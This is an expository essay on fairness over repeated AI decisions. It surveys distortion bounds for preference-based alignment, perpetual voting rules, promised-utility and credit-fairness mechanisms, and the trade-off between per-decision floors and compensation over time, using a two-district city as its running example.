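# Compensating groups across an AI system's decisions when the system may be stopped, retrained, copied or replaced

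## Repeated decisions and what a cumulative guarantee promises

Compensating groups over time means treating them fairly across a series of decisions instead of within each one. A city that can afford one large project a year may build a library in one district now and a park in the other next year, so that each district loses one decision but neither loses overall. The same idea applies to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that repeatedly makes decisions for the same population, such as which repairs a city carries out or which neighbourhood gets extra buses. The system's operator (the organisation that deploys it) can stop it, retrain it, run several copies of it or replace it, possibly while one group is still waiting for its turn. Little research covers both compensation over time and these changes to the system. Most relevant results come from voting theory, economics, machine learning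 and the study of online algorithms (procedures that must act before all their input has arrived), and many apply to AI systems only by analogy.

### From preferences to a decision

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models a deployed AI system as a social choice function, which maps the preferences of the people the system affects to an outcome. The term comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. The model leaves out the system's inner workings, so it applies equally to a large neural network and a short program that counts votes. In its simplest form, the function bases today's decision only on today's preferences, although voting theorists have designed rules that also take earlier rounds into account.

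Preference data usually contain less information than one would like. Economists express the strength of a preference as a utility, a number for how much a person gains from an option. Few people can state such numbers reliably, but most can rank options, so voting rules generally use rankings. Developers of language models mostly collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses. Neither format records how strong a preference is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one split evenly between two strongly opposed camps, because each option wins half the time in both cases.

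### Social welfare and distortion

Social welfare is the sum (or the average) of the utilities that a decision gives the people it affects. A rule that uses only rankings can choose an option with far less social welfare than the best one. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Suppose that 50 of 100 citizens prefer option A to option B and the other 50 prefer B to A. The rankings are evenly split, so the rule can just as well choose A. But A's supporters barely care which option is chosen and have a utility of about 1/2 for each, while B's supporters have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. Option A therefore yields a welfare of about 25, and option B yields about 75, three times as much.

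Distortion is the worst-case version of this ratio:

distortion = the largest possible value of (best achievable social welfare ÷ social welfare of the chosen option),

where "largest possible" ranges over all utilities consistent with the information that the rule received. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the example 3 is indeed the worst case, provided that each citizen's two utilities add up to 1. Everyone who ranks A first values it at 1/2 or more, so A's welfare cannot fall below 25, and B's cannot exceed the remaining 75. More options make matters worse. For a rule that involves no chance, the best possible distortion grows with the square of the number of options, as Anshelevich and colleagues report, and randomisation brings it down only to roughly the square root.

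In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) applied the concept of distortion to language models trained on human comparisons. They assume that these comparisons are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y), both between 0 and 1, prefers x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x more than 99 per cent of the time, while a difference of 0.01 leaves the choice close to a coin toss. Because of this noise, how often people choose an option partly reflects how strongly they prefer it, so distortion no longer has to grow with the number of options.

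It does not disappear, however. If each person supplies a single comparison and there are many options, no training method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. The proof rests on a small minority with a great deal at stake. With β = 5, let about 2.5 per cent of users value one special option at 1 and all others at 0, and let everyone else value the special option at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every pair of options then splits the population almost exactly evenly. The special option has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, yet the comparisons look the same whichever option is the special one, so a method can find it only by luck. (The absolute amounts here are tiny. Distortion is a ratio and takes no account of that.)

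The answer to how close existing methods come to this limit has recently changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, fits one reward score to everybody's comparisons and then trains the model towards high-scoring responses while keeping it close to a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses no reward score and instead trains the model towards a way of responding that no other beats on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that NLHF attains the best possible distortion in every setting they considered. For RLHF they found cases in which distortion grows exponentially with β. In their construction, one response dominates the comparison data, so the fitted scores are accurate for that response but rank two others in the wrong order. The reference model almost never produces the dominant response,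 so the result of training depends on how the scores rank the other two.

That construction needs comparison data that differ sharply from the reference model's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that caps extreme reward scores. In a representative regime, distortion is on the order of βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the mismatch between the two distributions on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, distortion is on the order of β, which is the best possible up to a constant. The exponential loss therefore seems to come more from mismatched data than from RLHF itself. All of these results are worst-case bounds on average utility that assume the Bradley–Terry model.

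### From one decision to many

A guarantee of this kind carries over from single decisions to their total. Let W_t(x) be the social welfare of option x at decision t, let x_t be the option chosen, and let best_t be the highest welfare available at that decision. Then:

if W_t(x_t) ≥ best_t / D for every t from 1 to T,

then W_1(x_1) + … + W_T(x_T) ≥ (best_1 + … + best_T) / D.

A system that achieves at least 1/D of the best welfare in each decision also achieves at least 1/D of the best total welfare across all decisions. This assumes that today's choice does not alter tomorrow's options or the information available about them.

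*Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) studies a setting without that assumption. In each round a new candidate challenges the current winner, and the rule can use only voters' comparisons of those two. If voters' costs are their distances to the chosen candidate, majority voting in a single two-candidate contest picks a winner whose cost to voters is at most 3 times that of the better candidate. After T rounds, the winner's cost can reach 2T − 1 times that of the best candidate who has appeared so far.

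This line of work does not deal with compensation, although it discusses rounds. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, have options arrive one at a time, like applicants for a single post, and judge only the final winner. Fujii and colleagues choose a winner in every round, but they use one growing pool of candidates and voters with fixed preferences, and measure performance by the worst single round. Neither paper adds up what a voter or group has received over the rounds.

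The sum argument gives groups no guarantee. A group is a set of citizens whose gains and losses count together, such as the residents of a district. For example, suppose a system chooses among the same three options in every round for two districts of equal size, North and South. The figures are average utilities per resident.

| Option | North | South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's project | 10 | 0 | 10 |
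| South's project | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A system that picks North's project every time attains the highest possible social welfare in every round, so D = 1, which is the strongest possible welfare guarantee. Yet South gets nothing for as long as the system runs. This can happen even without a tie between the two projects. If North's project were worth 11 instead of 10, a system that maximised welfare would have to choose it every time. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem within a single decision, where NLHF's guarantee for the whole population does not extend to its subgroups.

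As before, rankings alone cannot show how much South has lost. North's residents rank their own project first, the compromise second and South's project last, and South's residents rank the three in reverse. Those rankings would be the same whether the compromise gave each district a utility of 9 or 1. Measuring South's loss requires the utilities, or at least an estimate of them. Asking people for more comparisons can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population. The example assumes that the numbers in the table are known.

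### Floor, guarantee, ledger and debt

One way to protect South is a per-decision floor, a minimum level of welfare that every group must get from each decision. The highest floor that any of the three options meets for both districts is 4. Only the compromise meets it, and choosing the compromise lowers total welfare by 2 per round.

An amortised guarantee is looser, because it sets a minimum that every group must get in total or on average over many decisions, rather than in each one. If the minimum is an average of 4 per round, North's project is allowed in the first round as long as South catches up later. If South's project follows in the second round, each district has 10 after two rounds, compared with 8 after two compromises.

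The ledger records how far each group is above or below what the guarantee promised it, which shows whether South has caught up. A group's debt is the amount still owed to the group because its total so far falls short of the guarantee. After t rounds in the example, a district's debt is 4t minus its total utility, or zero if that difference is negative. After one round of North's project, South's total is 0 and the guarantee is 4, so South's debt is 4. The second round then has three possible outcomes.

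| Decisions so far | North's total | South's total | Guaranteed to each | Debt to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's project | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| North's project, then North's again | 20 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| North's project, then the compromise | 14 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| North's project, then South's | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The compromise keeps the debt from growing but doesn't reduce it, because the 4 that South receives only covers the 4 that the guarantee adds in the same round. The debt shrinks only when South gets more than 4 in a round. South's own project gives it 10, of which 6 can go towards old debt. Three of North's projects in a row create a debt of 12, which two of South's projects clear exactly. South is compensated by winning later decisions, not with money, and in this example North gets nothing from the rounds that South wins.

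### What repayment depends on

The debt of 4 can therefore be repaid only through decisions that the system has not yet made, and there must be enough of them. The number of decisions the system will make before it stops is its horizon. After losing the first round, South can still get everything it was promised if the horizon is two, but it ends with nothing if the horizon is one, because the decision that would have compensated it never comes. Usually no one knows the horizon in advance, but it may be possible to estimate the stopping risk p, the probability that no further decision follows the present one. Even if there are many rounds, the later ones must include options that give South more than its guaranteed 4. If only compromises remain, the debt stays at 4 however long the system runs.

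The record also has to survive. Suppose the operator replaces the system after the first round and the new one starts with an empty ledger. Both districts then stand at zero, North's project is again as good a choice as South's, and the debt to South disappears without anyone deciding to cancel it. The guarantee may even appear to hold, because an auditor who looks only at the new system's decisions would not see the round that South lost.

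Compensation also requires someone to be bound to ensure that South's project is chosen in the second round, even though North's residents would each be better off by 10 if the system favoured them again, and the operator may have its own reasons to agree with them. The ledger records South's loss, but South has no assurance of compensation if whoever controls the second decision is free to disregard that record. The obligation might fall on the operator or an outside institution, or it might be built into the model itself.

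## How a ledger turns past losses into later decisions

To compensate South, a system needs a rule that makes its next decision depend on the ledger. It could use one designed for committees that vote repeatedly, planners who hand out scarce goods or organisations that share machines.

### Weighting votes by past wins

In 2020 Martin Lackner introduced perpetual voting, in which the same people vote round after round and the voting rule takes earlier outcomes into account. Voters mark every option they approve of, and a round satisfies a voter if one of those options wins. In one of the simplest rules, each person's vote has a weight of

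1 / (1 + s),

where s is the number of past rounds that satisfied that person. The rule adds up the weights behind each option and picks the option with the largest total. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, which drops to 1/2 after one satisfying round, to 1/3 after two, and so on. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, call this rule Perpetual PAV, after proportional approval voting, a method for electing committees.

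Suppose North has 60 residents, South has 40, and each resident approves only their own district's project. Ten rounds then go as follows, with ties going to North.

| Round | Weight behind North's project | Weight behind South's project | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | North |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | South |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | North |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | North (tie) |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | South |
| 6 | 15 | 13.3 | North |
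| 7 | 12 | 13.3 | South |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | North |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | North (tie) |
| 10 | 8.6 | 10 | South |

North wins six rounds and South four, in proportion to their populations, whereas a simple majority vote would have given North all ten. Breaking ties in South's favour changes the order of the wins but not the totals. Lackner and Maly show that, as long as each person keeps approving the same single option, the rule gives every group at least its population share of the rounds, rounded down, after any number of rounds. After ten rounds, North must have at least six and South at least four, so no other result is possible.

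This ledger counts the rounds that satisfy each district, not the utility each district receives. If all 100 residents also approved the compromise, it would have everyone's weight behind it and win every round. The ledger would then show both districts as fully satisfied, although each would get a utility of 4 per round and could get more by taking turns.

### Limits on losing

Perpetual PAV is a win-based rule, meaning that a person's weight depends only on how many rounds they have won. In a loss-based rule, it depends only on how many they have lost. Lackner and Maly prove that no loss-based rule can reliably divide the rounds in proportion to group size. Suppose every loss raises a person's weight by 10 per cent. South loses the first few rounds, until its 40 residents outweigh North's 60, and from then on the districts take turns. In the long run each wins half the time, because the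 rule evens out losses regardless of how many people share them.

Neither kind of rule can guarantee bounded dry spells, meaning a fixed limit on how many rounds in a row a person can lose. For example, South might share the city with two districts of the same size, East and West. For 40 rounds South sides alternately with East against West and with West against East, and wins every time. South now has 40 wins and the others have 20 each. If East and West then unite against South, Perpetual PAV lets them win the next 61 rounds. A longer run of alternating alliances would produce a longer dry spell. South, with a third of the population, has still won 40 of the 101 rounds, so the rule gives it a fair total but doesn't limit how long it waits for its next win.

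A rule called Perpetual Reset limits how many times in a row a person can lose. It adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and sets the weight back to 1 after a win. With n voters, nobody loses 2n − 2 rounds in a row. However, the rule is less proportional. In the city split 60 to 40 between North and South, South's weight doubles after its first loss, which gives it 80 against North's 60. The districts then alternate, and each wins five of the ten rounds.

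Lackner and Maly consider a third requirement, that unanimous decisions should not affect contested ones. Perpetual PAV violates it. If the city inserts two unanimous decisions before the first contested one, North wins the first two contested rounds (by 20 to 13.3, then 15 to 13.3) instead of only the first. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore change the results of contested decisions by adding unanimous ones.

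One rule, Perpetual Consensus, is proportional in simple cases like the 60–40 city, bounds dry spells and ignores unanimous decisions. Every round adds 1 to each person's weight. The rule then takes a total of n away from the winners, in equal parts. For districts whose residents always vote alike, this amounts to crediting each district with its share of the population in every round and charging it 1 for every win. North starts at 0.6 and South at 0.4, and the higher balance wins:

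new balance = old balance + population share − (1 if the district won, otherwise 0).

North, South, North, South and North win in turn, after which both balances return to their starting values. Perpetual Consensus never gives a group more than its share rounded up, but with other numbers of groups and rounds it can give a group less than its share rounded down.

A limit on consecutive losses still allows a person to lose most decisions. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) looks for a limit on each person's total losses instead. It assumes that conflict is rare, because if two people want opposite things in every round, one of them must lose at least half the time under any rule. With two options per round, let C be the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of people has no option that both approve. Some rule then ensures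 that nobody loses more than about √(T · C) times over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With k options, the bound becomes T^(1 − 1/k) · C^(1/k). This is close to the best possible. Even when no pair conflicts more than once, any rule can be forced to give someone 50 losses over 10,000 rounds with two options each.

The proof does not yield a practical procedure, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues give one with a weaker bound, which for two options grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. It multiplies a person's weight by a fixed factor after each loss. The more obvious policy of always siding with whoever has lost the most rounds does far worse, because satisfying that person may mean a loss for everybody else. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a sequence in which this policy makes some people lose about half of all rounds, even though no two people conflict more than once.

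These bounds do not cover North and South. Their residents conflict in every round, so C equals T and the limit on losses is at least the number of rounds. The result protects people whose opponents change from one decision to the next, but not a permanent minority.

### Carrying a promise forward

Economists have approached the problem from the other end. In the promised-utility framework, which dates from the late 1980s, the ledger holds what each party is still to receive. Every decision pays part of that now and carries the rest forward. Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, apply it to a planner who repeatedly gives a single resource to one of several parties and cannot compensate the others with money. Let U_i be the average utility per round that the planner has promised party i from now on. Let γ, a number between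 0 and 1, be the factor by which each round counts for less than the one before it. The promise must satisfy

U_i = E[(1 − γ) · u_i · p_i + γ · W_i].

Here u_i is what the resource is worth to party i in this round, p_i is the probability that party i gets it, and W_i is the promise that party i takes into the next round. E is the expected value over how much each party will want the resource, which the planner does not know in advance. The planner must also be able to keep every new set of promises. It needs no record of the past other than the current promises, because two histories that leave the same promises call for the same decisions.

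In the two-district example the utilities are known, so the recursion reduces to arithmetic:

new promise = (old promise − (1 − γ) × utility received) / γ.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the system promises each district an average of 5. If it picks North's project first, South receives nothing, so its promise rises to 5/0.9, or about 5.56. North receives 10, so its promise falls to (5 − 1)/0.9, or about 4.44. If the system picks South's project next, South's promise falls to about 5.06 and North's rises to about 4.94. South's promise ends slightly above 5 because its project came second and so counted for less. Dividing by γ works like adding interest to whatever the system postpones.

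The recursion also means that the system must choose South's project by the seventh round. Six losses in a row raise South's promise to 9.41, and a seventh would raise it to 10.45. The system could not deliver that, because South gets only 10 per round even if it wins every time. Perpetual Reset needed a special weighting to limit dry spells, whereas here the limit follows from requiring that the system can keep its promises.

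### Priority for those who lent first

Computer scientists faced a similar problem with shared machines, where each participant owns part of the capacity and lends out what it does not need. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, give an example in which three participants each own one unit. The usual memoryless rule ignores earlier rounds and makes the smallest share in each round as large as possible. Zahedi and Freeman's own mechanism is called LendRecoup.

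| Participant | Wants in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Gets under the memoryless rule | Gets under LendRecoup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 (total 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 0 (total 3) |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 (total 1) | 0, 0, 3 (total 3) |

Without a ledger, C lends its unit twice and gets no priority when it later needs capacity. LendRecoup adds one credit for each unit lent and subtracts one for each unit borrowed. By the third round, C has 2 credits, so it can claim its own unit plus 2 more. A and B each owe 1 credit, which cancels their claims to their own units, so C receives all three units.

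Zahedi and Freeman call a mechanism credit fair if some system of credits can meet five conditions:

- Lenders never lose credits and borrowers never gain them, and no balance changes by more than the amount lent or borrowed.
- A lender earns at least one credit for every unit by which the others' combined use exceeds what they own.
- The total number of credits never grows.
- Participants who are not in debt can always get back at least what they own, if they need it. For participants in debt, that minimum falls by what they owe.
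- Nobody gets more than their own units plus credits while someone else who needs more gets less than theirs.

If a credit-fair mechanism also leaves no useful capacity idle, then after every round each participant has done at least as well in total as it would have alone. Zahedi and Freeman tested LendRecoup on demand data from a Google computing cluster, with 50 participants and 500 rounds, and no participant ended up worse off than it would have been alone. Under a rule that favours whoever has received least so far relative to what they own, about 36 per cent of participants ended up worse off than alone, though the worst-hit participant lost only about 4 per cent on average. That rule produced a smaller gap between the worst-off and best-off participants, after adjusting for what each owned.

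C's case is only partly comparable to South's. C lent capacity it had no use for, so if the system had stopped after the second round, C would have been no worse off than if it had stayed out. South, however, bears a real loss from the first round. So credit fairness fits a district that lends out idle buses better than one that goes without its library.

A ledger can also reward participants for misreporting their needs. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no mechanism that treats participants alike whatever their names can be credit fair, avoid waste and make honest reporting every participant's best choice. Their proof uses an example with three participants and five rounds, in which any mechanism that meets the other conditions rewards a lie. One participant needs 1, 2, 0, 0 and 3 units, and receives 4 units in total if it reports honestly. If it pretends to need nothing in the first round,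 it gives up 1 unit and becomes a lender. Its credit then brings it an extra half unit in the second round and an extra unit in the fifth, for a total of 4.5.

### Hiding satisfaction

In perpetual voting, a group can gain by concealing a win. Suppose all 100 residents of the two districts want a water main repaired, and the next decision is between North's project and South's. If everyone votes honestly, the repair satisfies everyone, all weights fall to 1/2, and North wins the second round by 30 to 20. But South's residents can safely vote for something else in the first round, because North's 60 votes are enough to get the main repaired. The ledger then records a loss for South, so South gets the repair and also wins the second round by 40 to 30.

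In *Online Temporal Voting*, Borodin and Lueger (2026) examine how much protection against such tactics is possible, using two standards. A rule is strategyproof if no false vote can ever increase the number of rounds that satisfy a voter. It is online strategyproof if no false vote can help the voter in the same round. They prove that every rule of the weighted kind described above meets the online standard. Withdrawing approval from an option that is losing anyway only lowers its score, so the winner stays the same, and adding approval for an unwanted option can only help that option win. South's lie does not contradict this, because the benefit comes a round later. The online standard is reassuring where voters care mainly about the present decision or cannot guess what comes next, but less so for an organised district that expects regular contests over projects.

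It may be impossible for a proportional rule to be fully strategyproof. Borodin and Lueger report that Dominik Peters proved this impossible in committee elections, even for a very weak form of proportionality, but nobody has settled the question for repeated decisions. They show that a crude rule comes close to combining the two properties. Voters take turns in a fixed order, and in each round the system picks an option approved by the voter whose turn it is. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a vote counts only on the voter's own turn and the rule keeps no record of satisfaction to distort. As the number of rounds grows, each group's share of wins approaches or exceeds its proportional share. But if the order happens to put North's 60 residents first, South may wait 60 rounds for its first win.

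Borodin and Lueger also asked how much lying weakens a rule that is proportional when everyone is honest. If one of South's 40 residents votes falsely, the other 39 still form a group with a claim to 39 of every 100 rounds. When many residents lie in different ways, their votes may no longer show that they are a group, and the guarantee can shrink to what a single voter could claim, one round in 100. They describe this second bound as loose and do not know whether any rule performs so badly.

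In Blanchard and Jaillet's model, only the parties themselves know how much they want the resource, so each has a reason to exaggerate. The planner discourages this by setting promised utilities so that a higher report brings a better chance of getting the resource now but a smaller promise for later. With the right balance, a party does best by telling the truth, provided the others do too. This loses some welfare, because the planner must sometimes pass over the party that wants the resource most in order to keep an earlier promise. Over T rounds, the average loss per round need not exceed the order of 1/√T. It can be as small as about 1/T when parties often value the resource almost equally, because shifting it from one to another then loses little welfare. These results assume that each party's utilities are independent draws from a fixed, known distribution. A district that has needed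 the same bridge for ten years does not fit this assumption, and the planner would have less information for checking its claims.

### People who do not vote

A ledger that relies on votes also has to record something for people who cast none. The natural choice is to record that they approved nothing, but Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) show in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* that this distorts the record. Under Perpetual Consensus, an absent person gains 1 unit of weight per round and never loses any for a win. Somebody who misses the first ten rounds returns with a weight of 11, while the average is always 1. Their absence has raised their weight as much as ten defeats would have, even if they would have liked every outcome.

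Other rules treat absence differently. Under Perpetual PAV, an absent person's weight stays the same while the weights of satisfied voters fall, so the absent person still gains a relative advantage. Perpetual Quota compares a person's wins with the support their preferred options have had among the voters. Someone who expresses no preference in a round earns no support in that round and so gains no claim, even if they were absent because of illness.

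Shah and colleagues simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, over 50 rounds. Absences made the longest dry spells longer and influence less equal under both Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota. They had little effect on how closely each group's wins matched its share, and the researchers suggest this was probably because members of both groups were equally likely to be absent. In a real city, turnout may differ between groups. If it is lower in South than in North, the errors will not cancel out, and whether South's residents return with inflated claims or with none will depend on the rule chosen.

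Shah and colleagues propose giving each person an artificial delegate, a small statistical model that learns from the person's past votes and fills in the missing ones. In the simulations, delegates kept dry spells and inequality of influence close to their full-turnout levels until people missed more than half of the votes, after which the delegates had too little data to learn from. The test favoured the delegates because the simulated voters had fixed preferences of much the same mathematical form as the delegates' model. When a real resident missed a vote, the ledger would record the delegate's guess about whether the decision satisfied them. A delegate that was systematically wrong about South's preferences would create or erase claims even though nobody had voted falsely.

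## A floor in every decision compared with compensation over many

Compensation works best when everyone knows the system will keep deciding for a long time and trusts it to follow its ledger. Even then, a per-decision floor is sometimes the better guarantee. Which is better depends on the options available, the number of groups and whether the same decision must apply to all of them.

### Floor, alternation and lottery

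In the two-district example, a floor of 4 permits only the compromise, but both districts do better by taking turns. Total welfare is 8 per round under the floor and 10 under alternation (an average of 5 per district), so the floor reduces welfare by a fifth. If the number of rounds is odd and known in advance, the system can alternate and choose the compromise in the round left over. After three rounds, each district has 14, compared with 12 under the floor.

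This result depends on how good the compromise is. If the compromise gave each district 5, the floor would leave both districts as well off as taking turns, and if it gave each 6, both would prefer it. The compromise also compares better with taking turns when there are more districts. Suppose five equal districts each have a project worth 10 to their own residents and nothing to anyone else. Taking turns gives each district an average of 2, so a compromise worth 4 to everybody is twice as good. Compensation is most useful when a few groups want incompatible things and the available compromise is poor.

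The system could also toss a fair coin in every round and build the winner's project. Total welfare is again 10, and each district can expect 5 per round, without any ledger. But a district that has lost three times in a row is no more likely to win the fourth round. A district that wins at most one of four rounds ends up with less than the 16 that the floor would have given it. The probability of this is (1 + 4)/16, or 5/16, for each district. The two districts cannot both fall short, so the probability that one of them does is 5/8.

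| Policy over four rounds | Each district's total | Total welfare | Lowest utility in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise every time | 16 | 32 | 4 |
| Alternating projects | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Fair coin each round | 20 expected, anything from 0 to 40 possible | 40 | 0 |

A longer horizon only partly helps. The probability that a given district averages less than 4 per round falls to about 17 per cent after ten rounds and 2 per cent after 100, but the gap between the districts' totals tends to grow. Its standard deviation after T rounds is 10√T, so after 100 rounds it is 100, the value of ten projects. Under alternation, the gap never exceeds 10.

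Economists call a lottery fair ex ante if it treats people equally in expectation, and fair ex post if every possible outcome is fair. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020), a paper on dividing goods, points out that repeating a seemingly fair lottery does not guarantee a fair result in the long run, and studies lotteries that are fair in both senses. In the two-district example, the system can easily achieve both by tossing a coin once to decide which district goes first, then alternating. Each district can expect 5 in every round, as with repeated tosses, and the gap still never exceeds 10.

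If a randomised procedure guarantees everyone a minimum share in every possible outcome, a procedure without randomness can guarantee the same minimum. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves this for goods that arrive one at a time, when the sequence of goods does not depend on the lottery's results. The intuition carries over to public decisions, because one could fix all the coin tosses in advance and the guarantee would still hold.

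The coin has an advantage over a ledger because nobody can gain from it by hiding satisfaction. Tossing a coin between districts is a form of random dictatorship, in which chance picks one participant whose preferences decide the outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that random dictatorship gives participants in the training of a shared AI model no reason to misreport their preferences. A participant's report counts only if that participant is picked to decide. Similarly, when voters take turns in a fixed order, a voter's report counts only on that voter's turn. By contrast, Borodin and Lueger cite a proof that any rule without randomness that maximises the wins of the least satisfied voter sometimes rewards lying.

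### Giving each group its own output

North and South are in conflict because a single choice applies to both. If each district could have its own project in the same round, each would get 10, and neither would need compensation. An AI system that answers individual users' questions can often avoid such conflicts, because it can give different people different answers.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove a guarantee for such systems that covers every group at once. They define a group's distortion as the welfare it would get from its own best fixed lottery over responses, divided by the welfare it actually gets. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their training method puts an upper bound on each group's distortion. As the number of comparisons grows, this bound approaches the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole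 population, about 2.5 at β = 5. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the system is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Overlapping groups make this difficult. If everyone belonged to exactly one group, developers could train a separate policy for each. But a user who is young, a parent and a resident of South belongs to three groups and can receive only one answer. Treating every combination as a separate group could produce 2^K training problems for K groups, with little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one lottery per group and answer each user with a weighted mixture of the lotteries of all the user's groups. After the user compares two responses, the method updates those groups' lotteries and weights. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but is inversely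 proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. The distortion of the worst-off group averaged 1.08 under the new method and 1.28 under NLHF, which trains one lottery for everybody. A uniform lottery over the coffees was better for the worst-off group than NLHF, with a distortion of 1.12. Compared with the uniform lottery, NLHF raised average welfare but lowered welfare for several groups.

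The main experiment does not test the bound, because its simulated participants always picked the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, which makes the bound infinite too. With noisier choices, at β = 4, the result was similar, at 1.09 against 1.27. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, and they describe the study as exploratory.

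The guarantee requires the operator to name the groups before training and to know each user's memberships during training and use. It measures each group against its own best alternative rather than setting an absolute floor for each decision, so a group whose best option is poor can have a distortion of 1 and still fare badly. It also applies to the group's average, which can hide large differences between members.

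None of this helps with a decision that binds everyone. A single library can have only one location, however much the system knows about the people who will use it. In the two-district example, every shared lottery yields a total of at most 10, so at least one district's expected share is 5 or less, half of what its own project would give it. Worst-district distortion is therefore at least 2. A coin toss achieves 2 in expectation, while the compromise gives a distortion of 2.5 with certainty.

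### The price of proportional turns

Alternation doesn't lower total satisfaction in the two-district example because the districts are equal in size and their projects are equally valuable. When one side is larger, each win for the smaller side satisfies fewer people. In the city split 60 to 40, choosing North's project every time satisfies 60 residents per round, for a total of 600 over ten rounds. Giving South its four wins lowers the total to 520.

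Such losses can be much larger. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) defines the price of a guarantee as the worst-case ratio between the highest possible number of approvals and the highest number compatible with the guarantee. The calculation assumes a planner knows everyone's approvals in every round from the start, so a system that learns them as it goes cannot do better. Teh compares guarantees of different strength. Justified representation guarantees at least one win to any group that is large enough, and agrees in enough rounds, to deserve one. Proportional justified representation guarantees a number of wins that grows with the group's size and the number of rounds in which its members agree. A group wins a round if the outcome satisfies at least one of its members.

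A city of 100 people illustrates the difference. Ten residents always approve the same project, and each of the other 90 approves only a project that no one else does. Without any guarantee, the planner would always choose the project the ten approve.

| Rounds | Approvals without a guarantee | With justified representation | With proportional justified representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
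| 200 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |

Over 100 rounds, either guarantee entitles each of the 90 to one win. That leaves ten rounds for the block, and the number of approvals falls by a factor of about 5.3. Over 1,000 rounds, justified representation still requires only one win each, so the factor drops to about 1.09. The proportional guarantee requires ten wins each, and the factor stays at about 5.3 because the required wins increase in proportion to the number of rounds.

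Teh proves that this pattern is general. With n voters and ℓ rounds, where ℓ is at least n, the price of justified representation is at most

ℓ / (ℓ − n + 2√n − 1),

which approaches 1 as the rounds come to outnumber the voters. For the proportional guarantee and stronger ones, the price can still be on the order of √n when the number of rounds is any fixed multiple of the number of voters. A long horizon makes it cheap to ensure that no sizeable group is shut out altogether, but it doesn't make proportional shares cheap.

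These losses depend on how welfare is defined. Counting approvals gives a block member's thousandth win the same weight as another resident's first. *Temporal Elections* (2024) finds that requiring everyone to win about a 1/n share of the rounds can reduce total approvals by a factor of n/(2√n − 1), again about 5.3 for 100 people. If the aim is instead to maximise the number of wins of the person with the fewest, the same requirement causes no loss. A per-decision floor is impossible in this city because no single project satisfies more than ten people.

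Finding the best sequence can be hard even when the guarantee reduces total approvals only slightly. Teh shows that maximising approvals under any of these guarantees is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For justified representation, the problem becomes manageable when the population consists of a few types and people of the same type always vote alike, as in the example of North and South. A planner may also settle for an approximation. *Fairness in Repeated Matching* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2025) studies how to assign each person one item per round, over many rounds, so as to maximise the smallest total any person receives. Its algorithm may miss the best possible total, but the bound on the error does not grow with the number of rounds, so the average error per round becomes negligible over a long horizon.

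### Combining the two guarantees

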